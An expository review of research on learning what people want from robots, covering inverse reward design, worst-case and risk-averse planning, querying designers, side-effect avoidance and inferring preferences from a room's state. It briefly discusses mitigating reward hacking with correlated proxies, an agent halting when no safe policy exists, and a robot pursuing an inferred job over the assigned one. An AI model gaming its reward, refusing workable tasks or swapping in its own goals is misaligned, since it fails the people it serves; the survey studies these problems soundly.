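Each dirt cell now counts as −1 and each lava cell as −10, so the shortcut scores −12 and the detour −6. This is more pessimistic, because no single candidate reward scores both dirt and lava that low. It is also easier to compute, since every cell has a fixed value and an ordinary planner can handle it, whereas the whole-path version needs a linear program.

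Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two before running their main experiments and found the per-step version much more robust. They suspect this has to do with sampling, because the whole-path version works only if a single sample is pessimistic about every type of terrain at once, while the per-step version needs only one pessimistic sample for each type. If they are right, the per-step version's extra pessimism was making up for sparse sampling, and a better sampler would narrow the gap.

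Both versions ignore how probable each candidate is. Suppose the fourth candidate had dirt at −2. Its posterior probability would be only about 0.0002, but the detour's worst value would fall to −12, and a robot that compared whole paths across all four candidates would cross the lava. A hundred samples would probably not include that candidate, so the sample size partly determines which rewards count as plausible.

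### Choosing a reference point

A worst-case rule also depends on which route counts as zero. If the robot measures both routes relative to the shortcut, the shortcut is worth 0 under every candidate. The detour has 4 more dirt cells and 1 fewer lava cell, so it is worth −10.4 if Alice likes lava, and the cautious robot crosses the lava. If the robot measures both routes relative to the detour, the shortcut's worst value is −9.6 and the robot stays on the dirt. The robot chooses whichever route counts as zero unless the other is better under every candidate. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because changing the reference shifts both averages by the same amount.

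Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the robot's starting state a value of zero under all the sampled weights, so the robot tends to stay where it is when very uncertain. The second uses the average features of the paths the proxy produced in training. The third compares a path with all the others available under the same weights, by subtracting $\log\int \exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$ from its value.

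The training features worked best as the reference. Alice's training path crossed 4 dirt cells, and relative to it the detour's worst value is −2 and the shortcut's is −9.8. The improbable candidate with dirt at −2 is no longer a problem, since it lowers the detour only to −4. All these paths include dirt, so much of the uncertainty about dirt cancels out. The researchers think this reference did well because their test maps resembled the training map and usually had a similar path available. They expect the best choice of reference to vary with the situation.

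### Between the average and the worst case

Less extreme rules take probabilities into account. Conditional value at risk averages only the worst share of outcomes. Over the worst third, the shortcut scores −10.1 and the detour −0.7. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a risk measure to the posterior over unknown transitions or rewards at every planning step, instead of taking the average as an ordinary agent would.

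Another option is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. In the lava example, the shortcut's value has a standard deviation of about 8.1 and the detour's about 0.5, so subtracting a tenth of the standard deviation from each mean makes the robot take the detour. This rule needs a reference point too, since measuring everything relative to the shortcut would make the shortcut look perfectly safe.

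In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) offer a faster way to compute the posterior over rewards and use its uncertainty to derive risk-sensitive policies. Their method learns from demonstrations and infers how good each action is before it works out the rewards, so it doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward. It is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels, and they tested it on two Atari games.

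Agents that use software tools face the same conflict between the mean and the worst case. In the benchmarks of *TAP* (2026), a hidden state determines whether carrying out a harmless request could do damage. Damage is rare, so the shortcut has a higher mean reward than the careful path, but its worst outcomes are far worse. Unlike Alice's robot, which is uncertain about what she wants, these agents are uncertain about the state of the world.

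### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Alice's robot considers rewards of +10 and −10 for lava equally likely. If the reward is actually +10, the robot gives up 10.4 points by taking the detour.

A better prior could arguably replace the special rule. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so driving over an unfamiliar thing may be more likely to do harm than good. If the prior made −10 twice as likely as +10, the shortcut's average would drop to about −2.7, and a robot that maximised the average would take the detour. But such a prior has to get the odds roughly right, while a worst-case rule works as long as the robot gives the bad outcome some probability.

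Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case without a posterior. Their agent starts from a reference policy and considers every reward function that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy over the states and actions that this policy visits. After rescaling the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximises

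$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R]^2}.$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the rescaled proxy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's pattern of visits $\mu_\pi$ departs from the reference policy's. A higher $r$ means more trust in the proxy. Across five simulated environments, the method achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalised such departures but relied on a fixed proxy. However, the correlation places no limit on rewards in states the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy had kept to dirt and grass, this agent would avoid a new footbridge as strictly as it avoids lava.

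Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. If Alice's robot could learn the lava weight before setting off, it would take the detour only when the weight was −10, and its average would rise to about 2.96, which is 3.6 more than the detour's average. The question is therefore worth asking unless the burden on Alice of answering outweighs that gain.

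In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor in settings where some mistakes are irreparable. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if every mistake were reparable, both the rate of asking and the regret (the amount by which the agent falls short of the standard it is compared with) can approach zero over time. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone if its current state is close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks.

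### Asking the designer to compare rewards

A question about the reward can be more useful than a question about the next action, because the answer applies to many later decisions. In Mindermann and colleagues' active inverse reward design, the designer repeatedly chooses from a short list of reward functions. She can see the behaviour each one produces, and the agent updates its posterior after every choice.

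Short lists help because they can leave out the best option. In the flight-buying example, the agent offers two rewards, neither of which leads to the nonstop flight the user wants. She chooses the one that leads to an 8-dollar daytime flight over the one that leads to a 6-dollar overnight flight, which reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. If a designer never makes mistakes, ordinary IRD can learn only which of $n$ proxies is best, whereas comparing them in pairs can reveal the complete ranking out of $n!$ possible ones.

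The agent selects the list with the highest expected information gain:

$$\mathcal{H}[w \mid \text{list}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\,\mathcal{H}[w \mid \text{list}, r^*].$$

Here $w$ is the designer's answer and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about her answer. The second is the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward, because she sometimes answers at random.

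Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a flight-buying task and a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, using 20 questions per run. Even randomly chosen short lists overtook ordinary IRD after as few as five questions, and lists selected for information gain did better still. In another type of question, the agent fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the rest. This worked well even when the designer set only one weight at a time.

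None of these questions can teach the agent about lava if the training map has no lava. Two rewards that differ only in their lava weight produce the same path on that map, so Alice can only choose between them at random. The agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about her answer, but it would have just as much if it knew her true reward, so the information gain is zero. Mindermann and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest choosing the environments as well as the questions.

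### One reward for each environment

More training environments would give Alice more chances to notice what she left out of her reward, but a change that fixes it for one map can break it for another. The divide-and-conquer method avoids this by letting her write a separate reward for each map.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* reports two main user studies. In the first, 30 people recruited online adjusted sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds, either one at a time or all together. In the second, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants saw the path the robot should take and tried to find weights that produced it. The researchers then measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best path, in new environments.

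On average across the two studies, people who worked on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time, and their rewards led to 69.8% less regret. Their ratings for ease of use were 84.6% higher. Part of the benefit could have come from the statistical inference, so the researchers also applied IRD to the rewards that people had written for all five environments together. The rewards written separately still led to significantly less regret.

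In follow-up studies with the grid worlds, separate rewards helped most when each world contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, each world was about as hard as the whole problem. Using separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five worlds but not with three, seven or nine.

Showing people the correct path made the results easy to score, but it also removed the step where side effects arise. A designer who has forgotten about the vase has no picture of the arm avoiding it. The studies show that people find it easier to turn a known path into reward weights when they work on one environment at a time, but that is a different skill from noticing that a path is bad.

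### Letting the agent choose the environment

Alice would still have to choose maps that reveal her omissions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* has the robot do this by proposing the environment with the highest expected information gain and asking her to write or revise a reward for it. Suppose the robot proposes a map with the lava shortcut and the dirt detour, and Alice can choose a proxy that leads to either route. The robot has 1.64 bits of uncertainty over the four candidates, and her choice would remove about 0.67 bits on average. On the original map, a choice between two rewards that differed only in how they scored lava would remove no uncertainty.

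The researchers had 14 robotics experts from their own institution design rewards for a simulated car over four rounds, and scored the rewards with seven checks for faults such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the robot's proposals led to fewer faults than those designed with random roads or with roads that a rule of thumb rated as difficult. Some of the most useful proposals triggered none of the seven checks. In several, the car narrowly avoided a crash, which an expert could recognize as bad driving but the checks did not detect.

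Each proposal took about 4 minutes of computing, since the program had to plan for 500 sampled rewards on each of 64 candidate roads. The car's physics were simple enough to solve these planning problems in batches, and a more realistic simulator would make planning much slower. The method also needs a collection of environments that covers what the robot will meet. It can propose a map with lava only if someone has put lava in the simulator, although that person doesn't need to know how Alice feels about lava.

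In their experiments, all three methods planned with the average of the posterior. Asking questions reduces the robot's uncertainty, but planning with the average doesn't account for whatever uncertainty remains, so a robot that ran out of questions before reaching lava would still take the shortcut.

### Asking which features may change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) combines questions with caution. The agent divides the features of its environment, such as the cleanliness of a carpet or the position of a box, into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It treats the unknown features as forbidden until the user says otherwise. It finds the best policy with a linear program, in which $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program sets $x(s,a)=0$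 wherever a forbidden or unknown feature would have changed.

The agent doesn't need to ask about every feature. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the others go through a closed door, with or without moving one of two boxes. The robot finds the best policy for every combination of permissions and notes which unknown features those policies change. None of them changes a third box or another door, so the robot has no reason to ask about either.

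If the user will answer only one query, about at most $k$ features, the agent chooses the query $q$ with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\ \big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the set of features the user would let the agent change, $q'$ is another query it could ask, and $u(q,c)$ is the value of the best safe policy after the user answers $q$. Suppose a safe route is worth −12, a route over the carpet −5, and a route through the door −8. If the robot asks about the carpet, its regret is largest when the user would allow only the door route, and that regret is 4. If it asks about the door, its regret is largest when the user would allow only the carpet route, and that regret is 7. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, because that query has the smaller maximum regret.

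This calculation requires no probabilities, which is convenient but can lead to a poor question. For example, if users allow dirt on the carpet 10% of the time and let the robot open the door 90% of the time, the carpet question improves the route by 0.7 on average and the door question by 3.6. Zhang and colleagues also measured expected regret, and their method still beat a faster greedy one except when permission was very likely or very unlikely. Their main experiment used 1,500 random layouts of ten carpets, each with at least one route that avoided the carpets. The advantage over the greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

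### When no safe policy is known

The robot may have no permitted route when it starts. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) let the robot ask the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Their method aims to ask as few questions as possible on average, which requires a probability that the user will allow each change.

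Suppose both routes to a switch require opening a door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other moves a box. The user allows opening the door with probability 0.5 and each of the other changes with probability 0.6. Asking about the door first takes only 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. Another natural strategy is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the change it needs that is most likely to be allowed. That strategy starts with the carpet or the box and takes 2.24 questions on average.

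Zhang and colleagues find such questions by tracking progress towards proving either that no safe policy exists or that one does. No safe policy exists once every route contains a forbidden change. A blocking set is a minimal set of changes that would rule out every route if the user forbade them all. A safe policy exists once the user has allowed at least one change in every blocking set. The blocking sets here are the door alone, and the carpet and box together. The robot scores each question by the share of blocking sets a yes would settle and the share of routes a no would eliminate, weighting each share by the probability of that answer. The door scores 0.75 and the carpet 0.5. In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, the robot asked close to the minimum number of questions using this rule. Calculating the true optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

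If no safe policy exists, the robot stops and tells the user that it can't do the job safely. Stopping is sensible when the job could break a priceless vase, but less so when it would dirty a carpet that someone will vacuum tomorrow. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that this makes the approach unsuitable when a user wants the agent to finish the task and minimize unavoidable side effects. The user can only allow or forbid a change, so she can't say that a little dirt would be acceptable.

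### What the questions demand of people

| Method | What the person does | Number of questions | What the agent assumes about the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inverse reward design | Chooses between rewards, or sets a few weights | 20 in experiments, with gains after about 5 | Better choices are more likely, with a known amount of noise |
| Divide-and-conquer | Writes a reward for each environment | 5 in the main studies | The same, with independent errors |
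| Assisted reward design | Writes or revises a reward for an environment the robot proposes | 4 rounds with experts | The same noise model |
| Minimax-regret query | Says which of up to $k$ features may change | 1 | Every answer is correct, and a safe policy already exists |
| Search for a safe policy | Says whether one feature may change | As many as it takes, 1.7 on average in the door example | Every answer is correct, with known odds of permission |

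The yes-or-no questions are the easiest to answer, and Alice doesn't need to have thought of lava beforehand, because the robot brings it up. But the robot needs a feature for lava before it can ask, and Alice has to understand what the feature means. Both methods also assume that permission for one change is independent of permission for another, so a robot that has been told "no" about nine carpets may still ask about the tenth.

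If Alice carelessly says yes when the robot asks about the carpet, the robot treats the carpet as permitted from then on and has no reason to ask again. An agent that expects some answers to be wrong would still assign some probability to the carpet mattering to her. Her later choices could then correct the mistake, unless she had misunderstood what the robot meant by "carpet" and kept making the same error.

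## The condition of the environment as evidence of what people want

Each of these questions takes some of Alice's time, and the robot may be able to answer a few by looking at how she keeps her home. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to mention it. The robot hasn't been told whether she cares about the vase, but it can see that the vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time.

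To infer Alice's wishes from the intact vase, the robot has to assume that someone was acting in the room before it arrived, that this person's actions at least roughly served her preferences, and that someone who didn't care about the vase would probably have broken it by now. The third assumption depends on facts about the world, such as where people need to walk and whether a broken vase can mend itself. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she had been indifferent, she would probably have knocked it over on her way somewhere else. So she probably wants it intact.

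The robot learns almost nothing from the same room about whether Alice likes walking on carpets, because the room would look the same either way. Dust on the vase is also weak evidence, because dust settles regardless of what she wants. Things that take effort to produce are more informative. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of an elaborate house of cards. A visitor who has never seen one will still step carefully around it, because it wouldn't form by itself and someone must have cared enough to build it.

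*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) also uses this argument to explain why doing nothing is often a sensible default. If people have already arranged a room to suit themselves, most changes will make it worse. Impact penalties make use of this, but they also discourage the changes people want.

### How RLSP works

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) turns this argument into an algorithm. The robot observes a state $s_0$ and assumes that Alice has been acting for $T$ time steps, starting from state $s_{-T}$. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top f(s)$. The robot knows the features and how the world responds to every action, but it has to find the weights $\theta$.

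The robot models Alice as noisily rational. Her probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ is

$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp Q_t(s,a;\theta)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_t(s,a';\theta)},$$

where $Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward she can expect from that action onwards, allowing for her own later noise. She acts almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best one when it is much better than the rest.

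If the robot had watched Alice, it could calculate how probable her path was under each $\theta$. It has only seen where the path ended, so it adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once. One route takes 2 steps and goes through the vase, the other takes 4 steps and goes around it, and she loses 1 point per step. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the longer route with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-2}) = 0.12$. If a broken vase is worth −5 to her, the probability is 0.95, and if it is worth +5, the probability is 0.001. A robot that at first considered these three attitudes equally likely, and then saw the vase intact, would give a probability of 0.89 to the one that dislikes broken vases.

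With many features, the robot cannot try every possible $\theta$, so RLSP searches by gradient ascent. It starts with a guess and repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that makes the observed state more probable:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

Each possible past contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability, given the observed state and the current guess. In a world without chance events, its contribution is the feature counts in that past minus the counts Alice would produce on average from the same starting point if the current guess were right. Suppose the robot sees an intact vase and its current weight on broken vases is 0. No past that ends with an intact vase includes a broken one, but an indifferent Alice would have broken it with probability 0.88. The gradient is −0.88,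 so the robot lowers the weight.

The gradient shrinks to about −0.05 at a weight of −5 but never reaches zero, because a stronger dislike always makes an intact vase slightly more probable. The robot therefore needs a prior that favours small weights, and Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian one. So the size of the penalty depends partly on the prior, even when the state of the room shows that the weight is almost certainly negative.

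RLSP returns a single set of weights. The researchers also wrote a version that samples from the whole posterior, which a robot would need for risk-averse planning, but it was slower and noisier and they did not test it further.

A robot that used only the inferred reward would mostly leave the room as it found it. To get it to do its job, Shah and colleagues add the specified reward:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

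They tuned $\lambda$ for RLSP and made a similar adjustment for the methods they compared it with. They also tried centring the prior on the specified reward, which worked about as well, although the sum was slightly more robust.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suggest a different likelihood, in which Alice in effect chooses the final state directly. The probability of a state is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all the pasts that could have led to it. This puts the observed state in the same form as other evidence about rewards, such as demonstrations or a designer's proxy, but it loses information about which states are likely whatever the person wants. If a person had no preferences at all, this formula would make every state equally likely, whereas RLSP would still assign a high probability to a fragile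 vase in a busy room being broken after a month.

### Five environments and three rivals

Shah and colleagues built five small grid worlds and compared RLSP with three other approaches. The first followed the specified reward literally, the second penalised any departure from the features of the initial state, and the third used relative reachability, which penalises losing access to states. In this comparison, RLSP was given Alice's starting state.

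| Environment | Specified reward | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
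| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train world, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. With the deviation penalty, the robot immediately breaks the train to stop it from moving, because the train's position is one of the features. Relative reachability avoids this because a broken train can never run again. RLSP infers a penalty for breaking the train but gives no weight to its position, since no preference about position would help explain the observed state.

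The apple world has three trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. The specified reward is zero everywhere, but RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in the basket, so the robot keeps picking them. Neither penalty gives the robot a reason to pick apples.

In the battery world, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery within 10 time steps. There were two batteries at the start, and now one is left and the train is running. The specified reward covers both the running train and reaching the purple door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties count it as damage, and in the hard version no reward for the train outweighs them. RLSP can infer that Alice used up the missing battery to keep the train running. The robot then picks up the last battery, waits at the door, and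 leaves only to deliver the battery to the train.

RLSP also infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because someone who wanted to get rid of them would have behaved almost the same way. This does no harm when the robot can only put batteries into the train. If there were also a bin, the robot might throw the last battery away.

RLSP's lead comes from the apples and hard battery cases, where the robot has to do a job nobody gave it. No penalty could produce that behaviour, and Shah and colleagues aren't sure it is desirable, since a robot might do the job it inferred instead of the one it was given. On avoiding damage alone, RLSP matches relative reachability in the vase and train worlds and does worse in the far-away vase world. RLSP also had a hand-written list of relevant features, which relative reachability does not need.

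Impact penalties have improved since this comparison. The computation needed to calculate relative reachability naively grows with the square of the number of states. But Turner reports competitive results in complex environments with a penalty based on a single auxiliary reward that the agent learned without supervision.

### The far-away vase

In the last environment, the vase is far from Alice's shortest route but on the robot's. RLSP gives broken vases a weight of nearly zero, and the robot walks through the vase. When Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting state with a uniform prior over all states, the robot went around the vase.

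The earlier example can be extended to show why. Suppose the vase is now far from Alice's route, so that she can reach her goal in 3 steps, or in 9 if she goes out of her way to pass through the vase. These are the probabilities the robot would assign to her three possible attitudes after seeing the vase intact:

| Value of a broken vase to Alice | Vase on her short route | Vase far from her route | Either situation equally likely |
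|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| −5 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| +5 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

When the vase is far away, Alice would have left it alone even if she didn't care about it, so the robot cannot distinguish indifference from a dislike of breaking it. If the robot doesn't know where she started, some of her possible routes pass the vase. In the test, she might have walked from the purple door to the black one. The shortest route between them goes through the vase, so the fact that it is unbroken is again evidence of what she wants.

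Shah and colleagues explain this as less overfitting, because a robot that doesn't know where Alice started considers a wider range of pasts. But Alice did start in the corner, and the robot that knew this correctly concluded that the intact vase revealed little about what she wanted. The robot with less information spared the vase because it considered routes Alice never took, and it would have been just as careful with a worthless ornament in the same place.

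Elsewhere, the uniform prior made little difference to the robot's behaviour. In the first vase room, it weakened the penalty for breaking the vase, but it also stopped RLSP from wrongly inferring that Alice liked carpets a little. RLSP had made that mistake with a known start because most of the few possible paths crossed carpets. In the apple world, RLSP inferred a weaker interest in apples because the basket might already have held one or two, but the robot still harvested apples.

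### How long Alice has been there

The robot also has to assume a value for $T$, the length of Alice's history in the room. If it assumes too short a history, almost any reward is compatible with the one or two actions she could have taken. The inferred reward then contributes little, so the robot falls back on what it was told to do.

When RLSP assumes too long a history, it still infers correctly what the robot should not do, but it underestimates how much some tasks matter. A vase that has survived 100 steps is stronger evidence against breaking vases than one that has survived 10. In the earlier example, one crossing leaves a probability of 0.11 that Alice is indifferent, and three separate crossings would leave only 0.002. But someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't care much about apples, so RLSP underestimates the importance of picking them. In the battery world,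 the robot has to suppose that Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in. No reward explains this very well, so the robot performs worse.

Shah and colleagues found that a wrong $T$, the assumed length of the history, never made the robot do worse than with the specified reward alone. They warn that this may be peculiar to their grid worlds, because real people make long plans in stages. Suppose Alice is moving house tomorrow and has filled her living room with boxes. RLSP treats the observed state as the end of her plan, so the robot may infer that she likes living among boxes. Recent changes can also lead the robot to infer prohibitions that don't exist. If a courier left a parcel in the hallway this morning and the robot assumes a history of a month, it will infer that everyone has been stepping around the parcel for weeks.

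### Sampling the past

The original algorithm adds up every possible past, which is feasible only in small worlds. Deep RLSP, which Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, introduced, samples pasts by working backwards from the observed state. One neural network guesses the action that came just before, and another guesses the state in which Alice took it. Repeating this gives a path into the past. The program then returns to the start of that path and simulates forwards, using a policy trained on the current reward. The update is the difference in average feature counts:

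$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

As in the exact version, an intact vase lowers the reward for breakage, here until the two sets of paths match.

Deep RLSP also learns the features $\phi$, by training a network to compress and reconstruct states encountered during random behaviour. The reward remains a weighted sum of these features. A more flexible reward could fit the single observed state by rewarding only that exact state.

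The method only partly removes the need to know how the world works, because it learns to simulate backwards but still relies on a given simulator to go forwards. When Lindner and colleagues tried to learn the forward model as well, the resulting behaviour succeeded in the learned model but failed in the real environment. Errors in the backward model also build up, so the researchers simulated no more than 10 steps into the past, which is a short history for a robot in someone's home. Results with up to 30 steps were worse.

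With the original hand-written features, Deep RLSP behaved like RLSP in all five grid worlds. The researchers then tested it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots have continuous joint positions and velocities. They trained a robot on a known reward and gave Deep RLSP only one or more snapshots of the robot in action. The snapshots included velocities, so even a single snapshot contained some information about movement.

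Deep RLSP learned to run forwards from one snapshot of a running cheetah-like robot, with an average score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for the original robot. Ten snapshots raised the score to 6,917. A simpler method that rewards resemblance to the snapshot, without simulating any past, scored 6,466 from one snapshot. For running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730. The averages come from three runs each and vary a great deal, but they don't suggest that simulating the past helped with running.

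Deep RLSP helped more where a snapshot did not reveal the whole task. It scored about 300 out of 1,000 at balancing a pole, while the simpler method scored 6. From one snapshot of the cheetah robot balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned a recognisable version of the skill, though the robot sometimes fell on its back. The simpler method produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots to reproduce it fairly closely. The researchers judged both skills by watching videos, because no reward function existed to score them.

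None of the MuJoCo tests involved a side effect, so the evidence that this kind of inference prevents damage still comes from the grid worlds. The robot in the snapshot and the robot that learned from it also had the same body. Lindner and Shah list learning from the effects of human actions, which is more realistic, as an open problem. In the balancing and jumping tests, policies trained for longer on the inferred reward did worse than those Deep RLSP had learned along the way, which matters for any robot that would plan with that reward. After the longer training, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

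### When the condition of a room is misleading

Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because the atmosphere meets this preference in spite of what people do. A robot that assumed people intended the results of their actions might even infer that they want more carbon dioxide. An impact penalty does better here because it discourages the robot from changing the atmosphere, whether or not people produced its current state. The researchers consider this limitation of RLSP minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable systems.

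Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess doesn't show how clean he would like the room to be. If a robot knows that rooms get messy by themselves and that cleaning takes time, it should conclude only that cleaning hasn't been worth Bob's time. If its model leaves out the way dust accumulates, it has to attribute the dust to something Bob did, and may infer that he wants it there. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) therefore needs an accurate model of what happens when people do nothing, as well as of what they do.

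A person may also have acted before learning how to get what she wants. A new owner who kills a plant by overwatering it didn't want a dead plant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to act well. It models the learner either as having no regret in the long run or as gradually approaching noisily rational behaviour. In each setting, it proves guarantees for some inference methods or shows that such guarantees are impossible. The observer in this work watches the learner over time, but a robot that sees only one dead plant can't tell whether the plant's owner was getting better at watering.

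Even a tidy shelf can leave it unclear what someone prefers. A mug on the top shelf shows that its owner accepted that place, but she might have been just as happy with the shelf below. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), which deals with robots that put new objects into partly arranged rooms, identifies such flexible preferences as a particular difficulty. Its robot uses both the current arrangement and earlier observations of the user arranging things.

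RLSP assumes that one person produced the observed state, but most rooms have several users. If one housemate keeps opening a window and another keeps closing it, the window's position shows mainly who touched it last. Lindner and colleagues expect that such cases will need new algorithms, because each person's choices limit what the others can do. Having several users can help when they agree on what to protect. If ten people on different errands have all walked around the same vase, a shared wish to keep it intact explains the detours in a way that their destinations can't.

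### Keeping things as they are and getting the job done

Alice usually gives a robot a task because she wants something to change, but the reward inferred from her room favours leaving it as it is. Shah calls this a status quo bias in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. If her room is messy and she asks the robot to clean it, the reward for cleaning directly opposes the inferred reward, and the weight $\lambda$ determines which one the robot follows.

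There is no obvious way to set that weight. Lindner and colleagues increased the influence of the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed, which they could do because they had deliberately chosen specified rewards that led to bad behaviour. A robot in someone's home has no information about whether its instructions left anything out, so it can't determine whether a change in its behaviour is an improvement.

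Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing, such as walking to the black door, and the things she preserved along the way, such as the vase. The robot would add only the second part to its own task. Observing several people, or one person with changing tasks, could help separate the two parts, but the researchers did not test this.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, replace the sum of the two rewards with a distribution over rewards. Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates a set of paths, some following one reward and the rest following the other, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains them all. Repeating this with different proportions of the two kinds of path gives a range of compromise rewards. An agent that follows any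 reward in this range does at least as well, by the true reward, as one that follows the worse of the two originals.

They tested the method in a small kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be reversed. When one reward favours cake and the other toast, the robot should make dough and then wait for more information. Adding the rewards lets the larger one dominate, so the robot may make toast without waiting. Multitask Inverse Reward Design and a variant of it were the least likely of seven methods to let this happen, although they sometimes left the robot doing nothing.

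The method can still rule out what the person wants. If both rewards also give pasta a small value, neither would lead the robot to make pasta, so under the main method the robot makes the dough and uses up the flour. The variant includes every combination of the two sets of weights, including one in which only pasta matters, so the robot keeps the flour. In the kitchen test that used a reward inferred by RLSP, both sources favoured another cake, so the test did not show how the method handles a conflict between an observed room and an instruction.

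Shah proposes that the robot treat the reward it infers from the room as a starting belief and update that belief as it interacts with the person. The robot would at first be reluctant to move anything on Alice's desk, but would lose that reluctance about the old newspapers once she told it they could be thrown away.

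## Learning a penalty from side effects that have occurred

A remark like the one about the newspapers comes before the robot has done anything wrong, but often an owner complains only after she finds dirt on the rug. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed a way for a robot to learn from such complaints while it stays in service, and they developed the method further in 2022. The robot keeps its task reward unchanged and learns a separate penalty for side effects.

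### From complaints to a new plan

In the first of the method's three steps, the robot collects reports, each of which gives a penalty for one action in one state. The reports may come from a person who approves or corrects the robot's actions, or from trial runs in a simulator. Suppose the owner reports a penalty of 5 for pushing the box over one cell of rug, and no penalty for pushing it over bare floor.

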